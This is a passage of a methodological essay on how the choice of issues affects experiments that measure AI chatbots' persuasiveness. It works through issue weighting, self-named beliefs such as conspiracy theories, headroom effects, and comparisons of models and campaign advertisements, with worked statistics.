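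Duplicates are easy to remove when two poll questions concern the same bill, but much harder when issues partly overlap. The machine-written part had separate sub-topics for net zero targets, the green energy transition, green jobs, renewable energy investment, electric vehicle infrastructure and transport decarbonization. These sub-topics came from three areas and produced 24 stances, as many as all of healthcare.

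Overlapping stances contain less information than their number suggests. If the issues come in groups of *m*, and effects within a group correlate at *r*, then *K* issues are worth about

*K* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With four stances per sub-topic and a correlation of 0.5, the 360 stances are worth 144. That is still plenty for estimating an average, so the more serious consequence is that overlap gives one subject extra weight. Researchers can allow for both by adding a random effect for the sub-topic and by deciding in advance how much each subject should count.

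Wording can differ systematically even in a short list. Hackenburg and colleagues print the ten original stances in full, and each of the four that lean towards Labour mentions a drawback. For example, one stance is that the U.K. should reach net zero emissions by 2050 "even if" food, fuel and housing cost more, and another is that it should end a tax break for private schools "even if" some have to close. None of the four Conservative-leaning stances has such a clause, and the one on immigration includes an argument in its favor, that lower immigration would help public services meet demand.

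The drawbacks may be there to bring popular ideas down to moderate support. But with them, a comparison of left-wing and right-wing stances in this set is partly a comparison of stances with and without a stated drawback. A chatbot arguing for net zero has to overcome an objection that participants have just read in the survey. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the larger set as uniformly phrased, which should reduce the problem. Researchers could reduce it further by leaving reasons and drawbacks out of all stances, or by writing two versions of each stance and assigning them at random.

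### Two people per issue

Spreading participants over hundreds of issues leaves very few on each. The second British experiment had 26,190 people in its AI conditions and 1,415 in its control group, spread over 697 stances, which is about 38 treated people and two control participants per stance. If chance alone decided who got which stance, about 90 stances had no control participants.

With these numbers, and a standard deviation of 25 points between people, the effect on a single stance has a standard error of about 18 points. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce this to about 8 points if first and second answers correlate at 0.9, but that is still larger than most effects anyone would hope to find. A hierarchical model would then give a stance's own data a weight of about 0.08 and rely on the overall average for the rest. A campaigner therefore couldn't use the experiment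 to learn how persuasive AI is on a single issue such as zero-hours contracts.

The small control group was reasonable because comparing two models doesn't require one. But for measuring how effects vary by issue, splitting the same number of people evenly between treatment and control would have cut the standard error for one stance from about 8 points to 3.5. Grouping issues also reduces the error. If the 697 stances divide evenly into the 15 areas, each area has about 46 stances, 1,750 treated participants and 94 control participants, and its average effect has a standard error of about 1.2 points. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between transport and immigration, but not a small one.

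### Which issues should count for more?

A simple average over a list gives each issue the same weight, but researchers can also weight issues by how important the public considers them, or by how often people actually meet them. If issue *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and effect δⱼ, the average is

Σ *w*ⱼδⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

In a hypothetical list of 100 issues, many are obscure policies, on which a chatbot is very persuasive, and a few dominate the news.

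| Kind of issue | Number of issues | Effect (points) | Share of public concern | Share of political conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 60 | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Middling | 30 | 6 | 30% | 15% |
| Prominent | 10 | 2 | 50% | 80% |

Weighting all issues equally gives an average effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.0 points. Weighting by public concern gives 4.8, and weighting by conversations gives 3.0. The chatbot's effect on each issue is the same in all three calculations. All three averages are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the expected effect for a policy drawn at random from the list, and the last is that for a political conversation drawn at random from real life.

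The size of the shift follows a simple rule:

weighted average − simple average = *r* × *c* × τ,

where *r* is the correlation between weights and effects across issues, and *c* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the weights are unrelated to the effects, *r* is zero and weighting changes nothing. With τ at 2.32 points, very uneven weights (*c* = 2) and a modest correlation of −0.3, the average falls by 1.4 points. An effect of 5.8 would become 4.4.

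AI may move people less on important issues, because people have usually heard more of the arguments on prominent ones. Barber and Pope suggest that an issue's importance may also affect how strongly party cues influence people's views on it. If AI does move people less on important issues, weighting by importance will lower the average. But importance varies so much from person to person that a single public ranking is a crude weight. A study could instead ask each participant how much the issue matters to them and weight by that answer.

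Political balance also depends on how the stances are weighted. Of the 697 stances in the larger British set, Hackenburg and colleagues classed 49.4 percent as leaning towards Labour, 31.1 percent towards the Conservatives and 19.5 percent as neutral or bipartisan. If an AI moved people 8 points on Labour-leaning stances, 11 on Conservative-leaning ones and 9 on neutral ones, the simple average would be 9.1 points. Giving the two parties equal weight would raise it to 9.4. An imbalance of this size barely changes the average unless the effects differ greatly.

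According to Simonsohn, the idea that stimuli should occur in experiments as often as they do in ordinary life goes back to Brunswik in 1955. For AI persuasion, the natural measure would be how often people discuss each issue with a chatbot. AI companies have records of this, but most academic researchers would have to use news coverage or surveys as a substitute.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of issues, which is *K*/(1 + *c*²). Weighting the 100 issues above by conversations leaves the equivalent of about 15, because ten of the 100 carry 80 percent of the weight. A researcher who knows beforehand that she wants this weighted average should give each issue a chance of selection in proportion to how often people discuss it, and then take a simple average of the results. Most of her participants will then discuss prominent issues rather than policies that would hardly count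 in the weighted average.

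## Experiments on issues that participants name themselves

A random draw from a list gives many participants an issue they care little about. Researchers who want to test strongly held views can instead ask each participant to name an issue. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez explains that when everyone in an experiment gets the same issue, some care deeply about it and others don't care at all, so researchers can learn little from the average about how people defend the views that matter to them.

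A participant describes a belief or a position on an issue in her own words, and a language model condenses her description into a one-sentence claim. As in the usual experiment, she rates the claim before and after the message, although some studies end with other questions about how strongly she holds the view. The claim states what she already thinks, so an AI that argues against it always argues for a lower rating. Hardly any two participants rate the same claim, and the treatment effect is an average over all their claims.

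### Conspiracy theories in people's own words

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used this design in two experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, they asked participants to name a significant conspiracy theory they found "credible and compelling" and to give the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose answer was actually a conspiracy theory, who rated the summary 50 or higher and who accepted it as accurate.

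These believers then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In the treatment group, the model received each person's reasons and rating, along with instructions to talk that person out of the theory. In the control group, it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
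|---|---|---|
| Believers in the sample, as corrected | 748 | 1,346 |
| Average belief before the conversation | 84 | 81 |
| Reduction compared with control group (95% interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Fall within the control group | 1% | 3% |

People selected for high first ratings tend to give lower ratings the second time because of regression to the mean, but the control groups' ratings fell only slightly, so this explains little of the drop among treated participants. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the treated believers ended up below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Belief had not measurably recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

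The sample sizes in the table are corrected, but the other numbers come from the original analysis. In 2026, *Science* published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September, and their revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20 percent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, even if some figures change slightly.

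Later experiments also suggest that the result doesn't depend on one set-up. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people to see whether the effect depended on their knowing that they were talking with an AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that it didn't.

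### The political issue a person cares about most

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, wanted to know whether arguments against a deeply held political view can backfire and strengthen it. Earlier experiments had rarely found this, but perhaps only because their participants didn't care enough about the issues. Velez and Liu asked people for an issue that they "care deeply about" and their position on it. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, turned the answer into a claim and wrote arguments about it. (The later experiments used the improved version known as GPT-3.5.)

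Participants in their second experiment rated their agreement with their own claim at 6.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their certainty at 96 out of 100. Three quarters had held the view for more than four years. They also picked, from a list of ten, an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about. On that issue, agreement averaged 5.0 and certainty 65.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Result |
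|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Four single-sentence arguments for the claim, four against, or two of each | No detectable change in agreement; certainty slightly lower in one group that read both sides |
| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after the first ratings | No detectable change in agreement; certainty up to 0.18 lower on a 1–9 scale |
| 3 | About 2,000 recruited | A passionate but civil paragraph against the claim, or an unrelated text | Agreement 0.51 lower on a 1–7 scale |
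| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against the claim, or an unrelated text | Willingness to defend the view 0.19 higher; willingness to bear costs for it 0.18 higher |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: willingness to defend 0.22 lower. Hostile: willingness to bear costs 0.20 higher |

The first two experiments had no neutral control group, so they compare people who read opposing arguments with people who read only supporting ones. The third is the clearest test of persuasion. Its effect of 0.51 points equals 8.5 points on a 0–100 scale, which is large for a single paragraph on the issue a person cares about most.

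Some of those participants may not have held the claim deeply, though. The published effect size implies that ratings in the control group had a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 0.8 for core issues in the second experiment. On a seven-point scale, that much spread means a fair number of them disagreed with a sentence that was supposed to express their own view. GPT-3 may have summarized their views badly, or they may have answered carelessly. Velez and Liu had recruited them from a different survey company and were worried about its data quality.

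The hostile paragraphs were written under an instruction to directly attack what the person had said. One told a supporter of free public universities to "stop expecting handouts". In both experiments that used them, the fourth and fifth, these paragraphs made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position. In the fourth, people also became more willing to defend it in public, but this part of the backlash did not replicate in the fifth. Someone who has just been insulted may become more willing to fight for a policy without thinking any better of it.

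### Plenty of room to fall

Participants who name their own issue start near the top of the scale, and the AI tries to move them down. A conspiracy believer who starts at 84 can therefore move up to 84 points, compared with about 39 for the average participant in the British conversation experiments.

This makes the raw numbers hard to compare. The 16.8-point drop in belief is larger than the 15.2-point effect among British participants who had disagreed with the AI's stance. But as a share of headroom, the effects were 20 and 15 percent in the two conspiracy experiments and 24 percent in the average British conversation. Differences in models and participants could explain this gap, but these figures are not evidence that conspiracy beliefs are easier to move than policy opinions.

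The same starting point leaves almost no room on the scale for a backlash to show. In Velez and Liu's first experiment, 71 percent of participants chose the highest possible certainty before they read anything, so the first three experiments were a weak test of whether arguments backfire. Velez and Liu recognized this and developed the two willingness scales for the last two experiments. Fewer than 1 percent of participants reached the top of the scale for bearing costs, although 13 percent reached the top of the scale for defending their view.

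Participants who start in the middle of a belief scale have equal room to move up or down. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. An experiment restricted to firm believers would have had little room to show the increase.

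### A sample of issues that people hold

Letting participants name the issue also samples issues automatically. The core positions Velez and Liu collected covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of the answers. In the conspiracy experiments, the Kennedy assassination was the most common subject, at about 15 percent, and 29 percent of the theories did not fit into any group. If each ungrouped theory counts as its own subject, the formula for uneven weights makes the mix equivalent to about 16 equally common subjects.

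The average in such an experiment is

Σ *p*ⱼ × (effect on issue *j* among the people who name it),

where *p*ⱼ is the share of participants who name issue *j*. This average answers a question about people: how far can an AI move someone on the belief she chose to name? An average over a random list of issues uses the effect among everyone and answers a question about policies.

Researchers don't need a random effect for issue to answer the question about people. Each participant is sampled together with a belief, so the ordinary standard error already covers the variation between beliefs. That standard error would be too small for a claim about other beliefs, such as the conspiracy theories that Americans will hold in ten years.

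### Person and issue come as a pair

The formula also shows that this design cannot separate the effect of an issue from the effect of who names it. A researcher observes the effect on the Kennedy theory only among people who named it. Suppose that an AI would move these people 18 points on any theory, because they are curious and open to argument, but would move people who name election fraud only 10 points on any theory. The experiment would find an effect of 18 points for the Kennedy theory and 10 for election fraud. The issue would seem to matter a great deal, although the entire difference comes from who named each theory.

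The error can also hide a real difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant variation between types of conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 for COVID-19. If more stubborn people chose theories that are easier to refute, the two differences may have cancelled out. The groups were also small, and the interval for election fraud ran from 5.5 to 15.7 points, so the experiments could easily have missed differences of several points.

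Velez and Liu's second experiment partly avoids this problem, because the same people considered both a core issue and a peripheral one. Researchers could also ask each participant for three beliefs and have a computer choose which one to discuss. They could then compare beliefs that the same kind of person holds, but they still couldn't observe how people respond when discussing theories they don't believe.

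Some researchers limit participants to one subject. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, so every theory concerned the same event. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in theories that are still emerging. But people have had only days to become attached to such a theory, so the result is weak evidence about entrenched ones.

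### What the summary does to the belief

Researchers can't pretest a claim that a language model writes during the survey. One of Velez and Liu's participants wrote that Congress should address the cost of healthcare, and GPT-3 returned nearly the same sentence. Almost everyone agrees with that claim, and it's hard to argue against. One of GPT-3's objections was that there is no one-size-fits-all solution, which a participant can accept without changing her rating. GPT-3 also sometimes put two questions into one claim or added a reason to the claim, until Velez and Liu changed the procedure for the last two experiments.

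A summary can also soften a belief. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to leave out the evidence and keep only the basic assertion. Suppose a man believes that Lyndon Johnson ordered Kennedy's murder, but the summary includes only the claim that there was a plot to kill Kennedy. If the AI convinced him that Johnson was innocent, he could still give the summary the same rating as before, and the experiment would miss the change in his belief. If a summary exaggerates the belief, the AI has an easier claim to refute, and the measured effect may be too large.

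About 91 percent of participants in the second conspiracy experiment accepted their summary, and the researchers excluded the rest before the conversation. The first experiment allowed a better check, because 303 people had named a theory that closely matched one of 15 fixed statements they had already rated. Belief in those statements, which no model had rewritten, fell by 12.0 points more than in the control group. That is less than the 16.8 points measured on the summaries, but the intervals overlap, and the effect clearly doesn't come from the summaries alone.

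Automatic wording can fail badly, as a different part of the study shows. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write petitions against each participant's theory, but dropped the measure after other people judged only about half of the petitions to be against the theory. For a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model had proposed a petition for more openness about aliens.

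### Whom the result describes

In the first conspiracy experiment, 72 percent of those who completed the opening questions qualified as believers. In the second, which asked more neutrally whether people found any such theory compelling, 65 percent did. The effects apply to these believers, each on a theory they chose, so the change in public opinion would be much smaller. If 10 percent of the public believes a theory, and all of them have a conversation that lowers their belief by 14 points, average belief across the whole population falls by only 1.4 points, assuming nobody else changes their mind.

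Many participants in the second experiment also seem to have been fairly sure of their theory, for example that Oswald didn't act alone, without caring much about it. On average, they rated its importance to their worldview at about 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

### Do entrenched views barely move?

These experiments are strong evidence that confident beliefs can be changed. Believers, who started above 80 on average, moved by 12 to 17 points, and the effect persisted among the most confident. It was smaller among people who considered their theory more important. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, belief fell by an estimated 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Personal importance does seem to make a belief harder to change, but 5.8 points is still about as much as the average single AI message moved people on ordinary policy issues.

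Most conspiracy theories make factual claims, and many believers may never have heard a detailed reply to their own evidence. Arguments about political issues such as abortion are more familiar and more often about values. There is less evidence on core political views, and it is more mixed. Those views hardly moved after single sentences, but shifted clearly after a civil paragraph in one experiment. The two studies can't show whether factual beliefs move further than political ones, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand used long conversations with a much better model, while Velez and Liu used short texts.

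Small effects on polarized issues in other experiments are therefore poor evidence that the people who care most about those issues can't be persuaded, since familiar arguments or a lack of headroom could also explain the small effects. But the most committed people may be missing from all of these samples. Costello, Pennycook and Rand point out that they recruited paid survey participants and that nobody knows whether the conversations would work on people active in conspiracy groups.

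## When the choice of issues changes a comparison

Many claims about AI persuasion are comparisons, for example that a large model persuades better than a small one, or that a chatbot persuades better than a campaign advertisement. Testing such a claim requires only the difference between the two persuaders' effects. A short list of hand-picked issues can estimate that difference well even if it badly overstates both effects. How good the estimate is depends on whether both persuaders argued about the same issues, and whether either is especially persuasive on some of them.

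### What cancels and what doesn't

A persuader's effect on an issue has four parts:

effect = overall average + persuader's general skill + issue's movability + fit.

An issue's movability is how much further persuaders in general move opinion on it than on a typical issue. Fit is the remaining difference, which comes from a particular persuader doing unusually well or badly on that issue.

The hypothetical chatbot moves people 10 points on foreign aid and 2 on the death penalty. A second chatbot might be slightly more persuasive on both issues.

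| | Foreign aid | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 10 | 2 |
| Rival | 12 | 4 |
| Rival's lead | 2 | 2 |

If a team tests both chatbots on foreign aid, the rival leads by 12 − 10 = 2 points. Opinions on foreign aid are easy to move, but equally so for both chatbots, so subtraction cancels the issue's effect. Testing both on the death penalty gives the same lead, 4 − 2 = 2. If the team instead tests the rival on the death penalty and the first chatbot on foreign aid, it gets 4 − 10 = −6 and picks the wrong winner. With the issues swapped, it gets 12 − 2 = 10, five times the real lead.

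Now replace the rival with a chatbot that is good at moral arguments and poor at explaining budgets.

| | Foreign aid | Death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 10 | 2 |
| Moral specialist | 6 | 8 |
| Specialist's lead | −4 | 6 |

Using the same issues for both chatbots still removes movability, but it leaves the difference in fit. If a share *s* of the participants discusses the death penalty, the specialist's average lead is

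6*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 10*s* − 4.

The specialist wins if *s* is above 40 percent and loses if it is below, so two teams could run faultless experiments on these chatbots and report different winners.

Differences in how easily opinions move on each issue cancel out of a comparison between two persuaders only if both argue the same mix of issues. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Anthropic's early experiment for comparing AI and human arguments across claims instead of within each claim. If the human arguments had more readers on claims where opinions move easily, humans would look more persuasive than they were.

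Testing two persuaders on the same issues helps more when their effects correlate more strongly across issues. Suppose each persuader's effect has a standard deviation of τ across issues, and the two effects correlate at *r*. One persuader's lead over the other then has a standard deviation of τ√(2(1 − *r*)) if both argue about the same random issue, and τ√2 if each gets its own. If τ is 2.32 points, as in the single-message experiment, and *r* is 0.9, these standard deviations are 1.0 and 3.3 points. At those values, giving each persuader its own ten issues would leave as much uncertainty from the choice of issues as testing both on one shared issue.

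### Looking for differences in fit

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, including Supreme Court expansion and whether to keep the penny. Each person read neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts by one of three versions of a small open model. Everyone got the same ten issues, so no group had issues on which opinions were easier to change. Extra training on persuasive arguments raised the small model's average effect on ratings from 0.10 to 0.18 scale points, and a further stage of training added almost nothing. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts.

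The differences between the five groups varied from issue to issue by far more than chance would explain. But the test included the neutral texts, so this is weaker evidence of fit than it may seem. If the first table above had a control group with zeros in both columns, both chatbots would beat it by much more on foreign aid than on the death penalty. The same test would find that the gaps vary by issue, even though the rival leads the other chatbot by 2 points on both. Dalmiere and colleagues also averaged each person's ten answers before their main tests, so those tests don't show whether the gain from training would hold on other issues. They acknowledge that treating the topic as a random factor might have been better.

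*DeliberationBench* compares the models more directly, because it tested each of six models on each of 12 topics. The models differed significantly on only one topic, American emissions targets (p = 0.01). Across 12 tests, there is an 11 percent chance of at least one result that extreme by luck. But only about 43 people discussed the assigned topic for each combination of model and topic, which is too few to detect a modest difference in the fit between model and topic. The models also were not instructed to persuade, and they might differ more if they were.

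### Larger models gain more on some issues

In the single-message experiment, all 24 models wrote about the same ten stances, so the comparison of model sizes doesn't depend on how easily people are persuaded of those stances overall. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasion rises by 1.26 points each time a model's size is multiplied by 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm). At that rate, a model ten times as large would gain 2.9 points on average (1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9).

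The gain had a standard deviation of 0.87 points across issues, or about 2.0 points for a tenfold increase in size. If the gains follow a bell curve, a tenfold increase adds between 0.9 and 4.9 points on two thirds of issues, and has no effect or a negative one on about 7 percent. A researcher who used only one issue could therefore conclude that size matters hardly at all or a great deal. Even with ten issues, this variation contributes 0.87/√10, or 0.28 points, to a total standard error of about 0.31.

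Model size may really matter more on some issues, or the gains from size may be roughly proportional to the average effect on each issue. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the second possibility about veterans' healthcare and affirmative action. If the gains are proportional, comparing models by the ratio of their effects, rather than the difference in points, adjusts for how easily opinions move on each issue.

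If the gains were strictly proportional to the average effects, the gain on each issue would be 1.26/5.77, or 22 percent, of the average effect on that issue. The gains would then have a standard deviation of 0.22 × 2.32 = 0.51 points and correlate perfectly with the average effects. The published estimates are a standard deviation of 0.87 points and a correlation of 0.35. Roughly checked this way, proportional gains would explain only about a third of the variance in gains between issues. However, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so ten issues are too few to estimate that share with much confidence.

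Part of the remaining variation may come from small models failing at the task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Larger models scored higher, and after adjusting for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Small models may fail more often on awkward stances. A weak model asked to argue that the U.S. should not ban solitary confinement for juveniles could easily end up arguing for the ban, and a larger model would then gain a lot on that issue just by understanding the instruction. This wouldn't apply to comparisons between the strongest models, which already had perfect scores in 2024. (A ceiling can also shrink the gap between models on popular stances.)

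### AI against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos made by people. The first experiment covered one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. A chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved it by 0.35. The second experiment had 5,267 participants and used three issues, a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The effects below are percentage-point increases in the share of people taking the side argued for.

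| Side argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement | Chatbot's lead (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 2.6 (1.7) |
| For in-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 | 1.4 (2.0) |
| For letting transgender people use the restroom of the gender they live as | 6.0 | 9.8 | −3.6 (1.6) |

(The leads come from separate regressions, so they differ slightly from the other columns.)

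Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had no consistent advantage over advertisements, and its average lead was very close to zero. But the three leads differ by more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.02, calculated from the standard errors). If Chen and colleagues had tested only transgender rights, they would have reported that advertisements beat AI.

It isn't clear that the issue caused this difference, because each issue had only one advertisement. The one on transgender rights was also the longest, at 60 seconds, and may simply have been very good.

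In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported two larger experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, and concluded that AI now beats campaign advertisements. They kept immigration and the minimum wage and dropped transgender rights. On immigration, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. This is a fair comparison on a single issue, because people were randomly assigned and the 6.8-point lead is far too large to be due to chance.

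The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used its effect from the 2025 study. They reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, which reduced the estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points. The standard error also fell by half, which is surprising because reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise.

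Both studies used the same two advertisements, so the results can be lined up:

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, immigration | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Advertisement, immigration | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Chatbots, minimum wage | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Advertisement, minimum wage | 9.7 | 5.9 (reweighted) |
| Chatbots' average lead | 2.0 | 7.3 |

Part of the change comes from dropping the issue of transgender rights, which raises the average lead in the 2025 data from about zero to 2 points. The lead then grows by another 5.3 points. Only about 0.6 of those points come from better results for the chatbots, and nearly all the rest come from lower estimates for the same two advertisements.

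On the full five-point scale, the newer chatbots' average effect on the two issues was about a fifth larger than the older ones'. On immigration, their lead over the advertisement also grew, about half because the chatbots did better and half because the advertisement did worse. The newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the instructions had changed too. In 2025, Chen and colleagues told the chatbot to keep each reply under 60 words, and it wrote a median of 281 words per conversation. In the first 2026 experiment, the median was 614.

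The 2026 study shows that chatbots can beat a real advertisement on immigration. It is much weaker evidence that newer models overtook advertisements in general, because the choice of issues, the advertisements' results and the instructions all changed along with the models. The experiment in which AI beat expert human persuaders on all ten of its issues is better evidence for an AI advantage, though those humans chatted by text instead of appearing in a video.

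### The same four models on two issues and two sides

The second 2026 experiment had no advertisement, but it is a good test of whether a ranking of models holds across issues. Chen and colleagues assigned 6,157 people to an issue and then to either a control group or one of four models, which argued against the person's existing view. These are the effects in percentage points:

| Side argued for | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
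|---|---|---|---|---|
| For immigrant tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against immigrant tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |

Grok comes last in every row, and Claude comes first in three of the four. Each model's effect varies far more between rows than the models differ within most rows. This makes the standard errors large, at 5.1 points for Claude's average effect of 18.7 points and 3.0 for Grok's average of 11.8. If the two averages came from separate studies, their difference would have a standard error of about 5.9 and could easily be due to chance. But both models faced the same four situations, and Claude led by 12.3, 2.2, 6.8 and 6.0 points. The standard error calculated from these four leads is only about 2.1.

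Claude's lead over Grok varies widely in points but much less as a ratio. Claude's effect is between 1.4 and 1.7 times Grok's in every row, which is what we would expect if its advantage were proportional. Its lead over GPT-5 doesn't follow this pattern, since GPT-5 did slightly better than Claude at arguing against immigrant tuition. On the full five-point scale, Grok is still last in every row, but Claude is first in only two. There is therefore better evidence that Grok was the least persuasive than that Claude was the most.

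Comparing the two sides is much riskier than comparing the models. Opponents of each policy heard the arguments for it and supporters heard the arguments against it, so the rows compare different people as well as different arguments. All four models seem more persuasive when they argue for a policy, which is the liberal side on both issues, but this result also depends on the scale. On the full five-point scale, all four moved people further when arguing against the minimum wage than when arguing for it.

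### Comparing results from different studies

When a newer study reports a larger effect than an older one, it is hard to justify crediting the newer model, as Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) show in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The estimates varied a lot, and about three quarters of that variation was not due to chance.

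Each study had AI and humans argue about the same subject, so the subject's movability mostly cancels out of the AI's lead over humans. But the human opponents ranged from ordinary debaters to campaign advertisements, so a model can look best in a comparison between studies because its opponents were weak. Leads measured in standard deviations also depend on how divided people are on the question. A 3-point lead is 0.2 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, but 0.1 if the standard deviation is 30.

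The models also worked on different subjects and in different formats:

| Models | Estimates | Subjects | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | Health (2), politics (2), propaganda (1) | All single messages |
| GPT-4 | 4 | Health (2), politics (2) | Messages on health, conversations on politics |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | 3 | Politics (2), a quiz (1) | All conversations |

No study in the set tested GPT-3 in a conversation or Claude in a single message. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but on different subjects in each.

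Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression. In a simple comparison, GPT-3 models did slightly worse than GPT-4 models, by 0.06 standard deviations. After they controlled for subject and format, GPT-3 models did better by a statistically significant 0.22. It would be strange if the older models were really more persuasive.

The table shows that the 12 estimates contain only seven different combinations of model, subject and format, and the regression fits six coefficients to them. The two groups of models overlap only in single messages on health, so the figure of 0.22 depends entirely on comparing GPT-3's vaccination messages with GPT-4's health stories. The vaccination study asked people how effective the messages seemed, while the health-story study measured policy support and intentions. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their regression may be overfitted,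 and this comparison is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

Two studies of the same method can also disagree because they used different issues. In the British conversation experiments, instructing a model to rely on information raised its effect by 2.26 points over a plain instruction to persuade. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction exactly, tested it on two issues, and found no overall benefit. They suggest that the instruction helps some models and hurts others, and their data support this, because it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive on both issues. But the British experiments covered hundreds of issues, so the results could also differ partly because facts suit these two issues poorly.

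### Which comparisons are safe on a few issues

The formula for the lead gives the chance that the weaker persuader comes out ahead on a single random issue, even if the researchers measure both effects perfectly. The table again uses a standard deviation of 2.32 points between issues.

| True average lead | Same issue, similar persuaders (*r* = 0.9) | Same issue, different kinds of persuader (*r* = 0.5) | Different issues |
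|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 33% | 38% |
| 3 points | 0.2% | 10% | 18% |
| 6 points | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |

The correlations are guesses, but it seems reasonable that two chatbots with the same instructions would persuade people more easily on the same issues. Comparing them on a few shared issues is therefore a fairly safe way to tell which is more persuasive, if the gap is at least a few points. The same goes for two sizes of one model, or one model before and after extra training. The size of the lead is less certain, because it may be larger on issues where opinions are easier to change. Researchers who report the lead both in points and as a ratio let readers see which varies less across issues.

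Using only a few issues is riskier when comparing different kinds of persuasion, such as AI with advertisements or statistics with moral appeals, because facts may work better on one issue and a personal story on another. Testing several advertisements per issue would help, but the comparison also needs enough issues to show whether the lead reverses on some of them, as it did on transgender rights.

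When persuaders are tested on different issues, and only a few issues are used, the results can't reliably rank them unless the gap in persuasiveness is very large. A few issues are also not enough to show that AI's advantage is larger on one type of issue, such as low-salience issues.
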